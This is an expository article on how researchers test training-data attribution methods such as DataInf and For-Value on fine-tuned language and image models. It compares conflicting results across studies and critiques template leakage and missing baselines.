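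## Class matching in fine-tuned language and image-generation models

Language models and image generators don't sort their inputs into a few classes, so the identical-class test has no label to match. Researchers adapt the test by fine-tuning a generative model on a mixture of task types, such as reversing the words of a sentence or calculating the price of a discounted shirt. They use the attribution method to score the training examples for a new query and check whether the top-ranked ones share the query's task type.

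This version of the test spread from an experiment in *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024). The paper introduces a method, also called DataInf, that quickly approximates the influence function for models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds an *adapter*, the product BA of two much smaller matrices. Only A and B change during fine-tuning, so the gradients cover only those weights.

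### How DataInf scores an example

To estimate influence, Kwon and colleagues approximate each layer's Hessian by the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the n training gradients gᵢ, with damping λ added. Inverting this average is expensive. DataInf instead inverts the damped matrix for each training example and averages the inverses, which gives a different result but has a simple formula. With the sign chosen so that helpful examples score high, training example k gets

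(1/λ) × [⟨v, g_k⟩ − (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨v, gᵢ⟩⟨gᵢ, g_k⟩ / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

in each layer, where v is the test gradient. DataInf adds up these scores over the layers.

The first term in the brackets is the gradient dot product, and the second reduces the contribution of directions that many training gradients share. Kwon and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry in the layer, so the factor 1/λ gives layers with small gradients more weight than they have in a plain dot product.

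### The original results

For text, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on three datasets: sentence transformations, math word problems with only the answer, and the same problems with a reasoning step. For images, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate three styles (cartoon, pixel art and line sketch) or 31 specific subjects, such as one individual dog.

Two metrics measure type matching here, AUC and recall. AUC is the probability that a training example of the query's type ranks above one of another type. Recall is the fraction of the top s examples that are of the query's type, where s is the number of training examples of each type. Perfect recall on a text task requires all 90 top-ranked examples to match, which is much stricter than requiring only the first to match.

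| Task | Types (training examples each) | Chance recall | Gradient dot product, AUC / recall | DataInf, AUC / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 10 (90) | 0.10 | 0.999 / 0.985 | 1.000 / 0.997 |
| Math, answer only | 10 (90) | 0.10 | 0.770 / 0.258 | 1.000 / 0.999 |
| Math with reasoning | 10 (90) | 0.10 | 0.772 / 0.258 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| Image styles | 3 (200) | 0.33 | 0.692 / 0.533 | 0.820 / 0.687 |
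| Image subjects | 31 (3) | 0.03 | 0.820 / 0.210 | 0.865 / 0.315 |

Kwon and colleagues left out LiSSA because it was numerically unstable and sometimes produced invalid scores. When they rescaled the gradients, LiSSA gave the same results as the dot product.

The dot product's recall on the math problems varies widely between queries. Its standard deviation is 0.388, close to the 0.44 it would be if recall were always either 0 or 1. The method therefore seems to have found nearly all the right examples for some queries and almost none for most. This would happen if a few problem types had large gradients and ranked first for every query.

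Kwon and colleagues compute the test gradient from the dataset's reference answer, whereas Hanawa and colleagues explain the model's own prediction. The fine-tuned model answered 35% of the sentence transformations correctly, and 20% and 31% of the problems on the two math tasks, so for most queries the scores concern an answer the model didn't give. Near-perfect matching doesn't require an accurate model, as the logistic regression that was right 35% of the time also showed.

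The results also don't show that a closer approximation of the influence function explains DataInf's better type matching, since computing exact influence for the generative models required too much computation. On RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, DataInf's correlation with exact influence was 0.64 in one setting, compared with 0.50 for the dot product. Kwon and colleagues call type matching a proxy, which they used because there are few quantitative ways to evaluate influence scores.

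### Conflicting results on the same tasks

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with smaller models and got very different results. They also included RepSim, which compares the last layer's activations at the final token. The table shows recall.

| Task and method | Kwon and colleagues, Llama-2-13B | Li and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Li and colleagues, Mistral-7B |
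|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations, dot product | 0.985 | 0.126 | 0.282 |
| Sentence transformations, DataInf | 0.997 | 0.244 | 0.211 |
| Sentence transformations, RepSim | – | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| Math with reasoning, dot product | 0.258 | 0.851 | 0.749 |
| Math with reasoning, DataInf | 0.996 | 0.852 | 0.680 |
| Math with reasoning, RepSim | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The task that was easier for the dot product in one study was the harder one in the other. No experiment isolates the cause of this reversal, but the two studies used different models, adapter sizes and training lengths. They may also have sorted the scores differently, since Li and colleagues describe examples with a larger absolute score as more influential.

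Li and colleagues also ran a direct counterpart of the identical class test, checking whether a method's top-ranked example has the same type as the query. On sentence transformations with Llama-2-7B, the dot product succeeded for 14% of queries, DataInf for 39% and RepSim for 100%. On a dataset of sentences expressing five emotions, where chance is 20%, the figures were 26.7%, 33.2% and 88.5%.

They conclude that influence functions work poorly on large language models and give three reasons. The first is that the Hessian has low rank, so its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and influence functions reduce to dot products. But a Hessian estimated from training gradients is non-zero in the directions of those gradients, where its damped inverse can be far from the identity. The gap between 14% and 39% also shows that influence functions and dot products can differ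 considerably.

The second reason is that the scores are unstable during fine-tuning. This reason is better supported, because the accuracy of DataInf and the dot product fluctuated between checkpoints while RepSim's stayed high.

The third is that weight changes needn't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples removed its safeguards and fine-tuning on benign ones didn't, yet both moved the weights by a distance of 0.13. However, influence functions also depend on the direction of the change, which this comparison doesn't measure.

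Li and colleagues checked the rankings by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections produced better models on the emotion and transformation tasks, while all methods did about equally well on math. This evidence is useful but not fully independent of type matching. If a method selects no examples of one transformation, the resulting model can't perform that transformation, even if the method picks well within each type.

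### A perfect score without fine-tuning

Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *For-Value*, got near-perfect results on the three text tasks using models that they had never fine-tuned on the data. Their score compares every token in the query's answer with every token in the training answer:

Σ_k Σ_k′ ⟨r_k, r′_k′⟩ × ⟨h_k, h′_k′⟩,

where h is the last layer's activations and r is the residual for the next token. This is the gradient dot product for the output layer, in the same form as for a classifier but with the vocabulary in place of the classes.

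For-Value had an AUC of 1.000 on all three tasks with Llama-2-13B. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, its AUC was also 1.000 and its recall was at least 0.989, compared with 0.826 to 0.892 for DataInf on the fine-tuned model. Passing the type test therefore doesn't show that a method has detected anything the model learned from the fine-tuning data.

Without the residuals, the score becomes a plain dot product of summed activations, which Deng and colleagues call Emb. Its AUC falls to between 0.73 and 0.85 on Llama and to about 0.55 on Qwen, which seems to contradict RepSim's success. The spread of the Qwen results suggests that Emb ranks the training examples in nearly the same order for every query. A method that always used the same order, with each of the ten types in its own block, would have an average AUC of exactly 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.32, close to Emb's 0.30 to 0.31 on Qwen. Emb probably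 favours long answers or large activations regardless of the query, so it is a weak baseline, and dividing by vector length might fix it.

In the comparison with other methods, the Llama results for DataInf and the dot product equal those of Kwon and colleagues to three decimal places, so they are probably not an independent replication. Deng and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest test AUC for each of the older methods, because the methods' performance varied widely during training and didn't track the validation loss. This choice favours the older methods and hides how unreliable they might be in practice.

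Some figures for a related image-captioning task can't be right under the paper's definitions. With three styles and 200 training images of each, a recall of 0.80 implies an AUC of at least 0.72, but the paper reports an AUC of 0.515 for the dot product.

A method that scores better on the type test also doesn't necessarily choose better training data. Deng and colleagues used each method to select 5% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each selection. The models solved 41.8% of test problems with the dot product's selection and 42.0% with DataInf's, although the two methods had scored far apart on the math version of the type test. For-Value's selection reached 48.3%, but its scores came from a fully fine-tuned model, while the other methods' scores came from a model with LoRA adapters.

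*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reuses two of the text datasets with the original split, model and adapter size. Its own methods train the model for five more epochs on the validation queries before scoring the training data, so the model has already seen the queries' answers.

### Templates that give away the type

In all five of the original tasks, a simple text search would find training examples of the right type. Kwon and colleagues put a different chatbot name in the prompts for each sentence transformation to help the model learn, so searching the training prompts for the name in the query would give an AUC and a recall of exactly 1. The math problems follow ten fixed templates, and searching for words such as "pizza" or "cupcakes" is enough to tell them apart. The image prompts name the style or contain a random string that identifies the subject,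 so a search would also score 1 on both image tasks, where DataInf's recall was 0.687 and 0.315.

The ten types of math problem cover fewer than ten kinds of calculation. The problems about reading hours, garden area and weekly savings are all solved by multiplying two numbers. If a method ranked a garden problem first for a question about reading hours because the model had learned multiplication from it, the test would count this as an error.

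A shared template may be a real cause. Fine-tuning on pizza problems probably helps most with other pizza problems, so a method that returns them may be correct. But the test can't distinguish such a method from a word search, so a failure is more informative than a pass, as with the class test.

Wording also appears to affect attribution scores outside these datasets. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn that writing structure, source and shared words can all produce the same score. They discuss an experiment in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to trace toxic output from a small language model. The document scores mixed the effects of toxic passages with those of shared function words and isolated unusual tokens. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%.

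*DataDignity* (2026) tested how wording affects a trained scorer that traces answers to source documents. With unaltered queries, the scorer's recall among the top ten results was 77% to 78% across four language models. When synonyms replaced some of the words, recall fell to between 24% and 57%.

Shared words can't be the whole explanation, though. Schoenegger and Roth compared gradient methods with BM25, a search formula that scores documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight. They inspected 60 pairs of result lists by hand and found that BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates, while gradient and embedding methods grouped examples with similar structure even if they shared few keywords. For example, refusals of unsafe requests appeared next to questions about the model's knowledge cut-off.

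### Missing baselines

Few studies of type matching include a text-similarity baseline. Kwon and colleagues do not include one, and RepSim and Emb both use activations from a language model under study. A fair comparison would include BM25 and an unrelated sentence-embedding model, each tested with and without the prompts.

Some related work includes text-similarity baselines. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) evaluates BM25 alongside DataInf and LESS. *DebugLM* (2026), which traces a model's answers to one of five training sets, uses two word-overlap measures and a sentence-embedding model as baselines. These baselines use only the answers, so that the prompts can't dominate the similarity. The paper also trains a separate one-billion-parameter classifier to name the training set, and describes it as highly accurate. Such a classifier can identify a text's origin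 without any information about how the attributed model used its training data.

Changing the datasets would also help. One could write each math type in several templates, or remove a query's own template from the ranking and check whether other multiplication problems come first. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) takes a similar approach to tracing facts, changing one property of the corpus at a time while keeping the training procedure fixed. Redundant documents and distractors both made attribution less accurate.

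### What to randomize in a fine-tuned model

A weight-randomization test would show whether the rankings depend on the fine-tuned weights, but there are several ways to run one.

The first is to randomize the whole model. Word overlap can still affect the scores, for the same reason that an untrained classifier can pass the class test. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the product of two residuals in an untrained model is about 1 if the next tokens match and about 0 if they don't. The output-layer score then adds up the activation similarities of matching tokens, so even a random model might do well on the type test.

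Another option is to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model. For-Value shows that a base model can produce excellent type scores. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that GPT-2's attribution scores were about as accurate before fine-tuning as after. Neither study reports how strongly the two models' rankings correlate.

The remaining option, resetting the adapters, is almost the same test as using the base model. LoRA normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model's outputs are those of the base model. Representation similarity therefore gives identical scores in both cases. For gradient methods, the gradient for A is zero and the gradient for B is GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, so the scores are computed from a randomly compressed version of the base model's gradients.

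After training, B is no longer zero, so the gradient for A also contributes to the scores. A ranking could therefore change partly because the scores cover different weights. Resetting the adapters twice with different random seeds would show how much of the change is noise.

No one seems to have published a test of this kind for an attribution method on a fine-tuned generative model. In their data-selection experiments, Deng and colleagues avoid fresh adapters by training for one epoch before computing gradients for the older methods. Bareeva and colleagues built the first versions of quanda mainly for image classifiers, and the BERT benchmark in quanda's current documentation also uses a classifier.

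A high correlation with the base model would be unsurprising on Kwon and colleagues' tasks, because a pretrained model can already distinguish pizza problems from garden problems. The comparison would be more informative on material the base model can't recognise, such as invented facts, because a useful ranking would then have to depend on what fine-tuning added.
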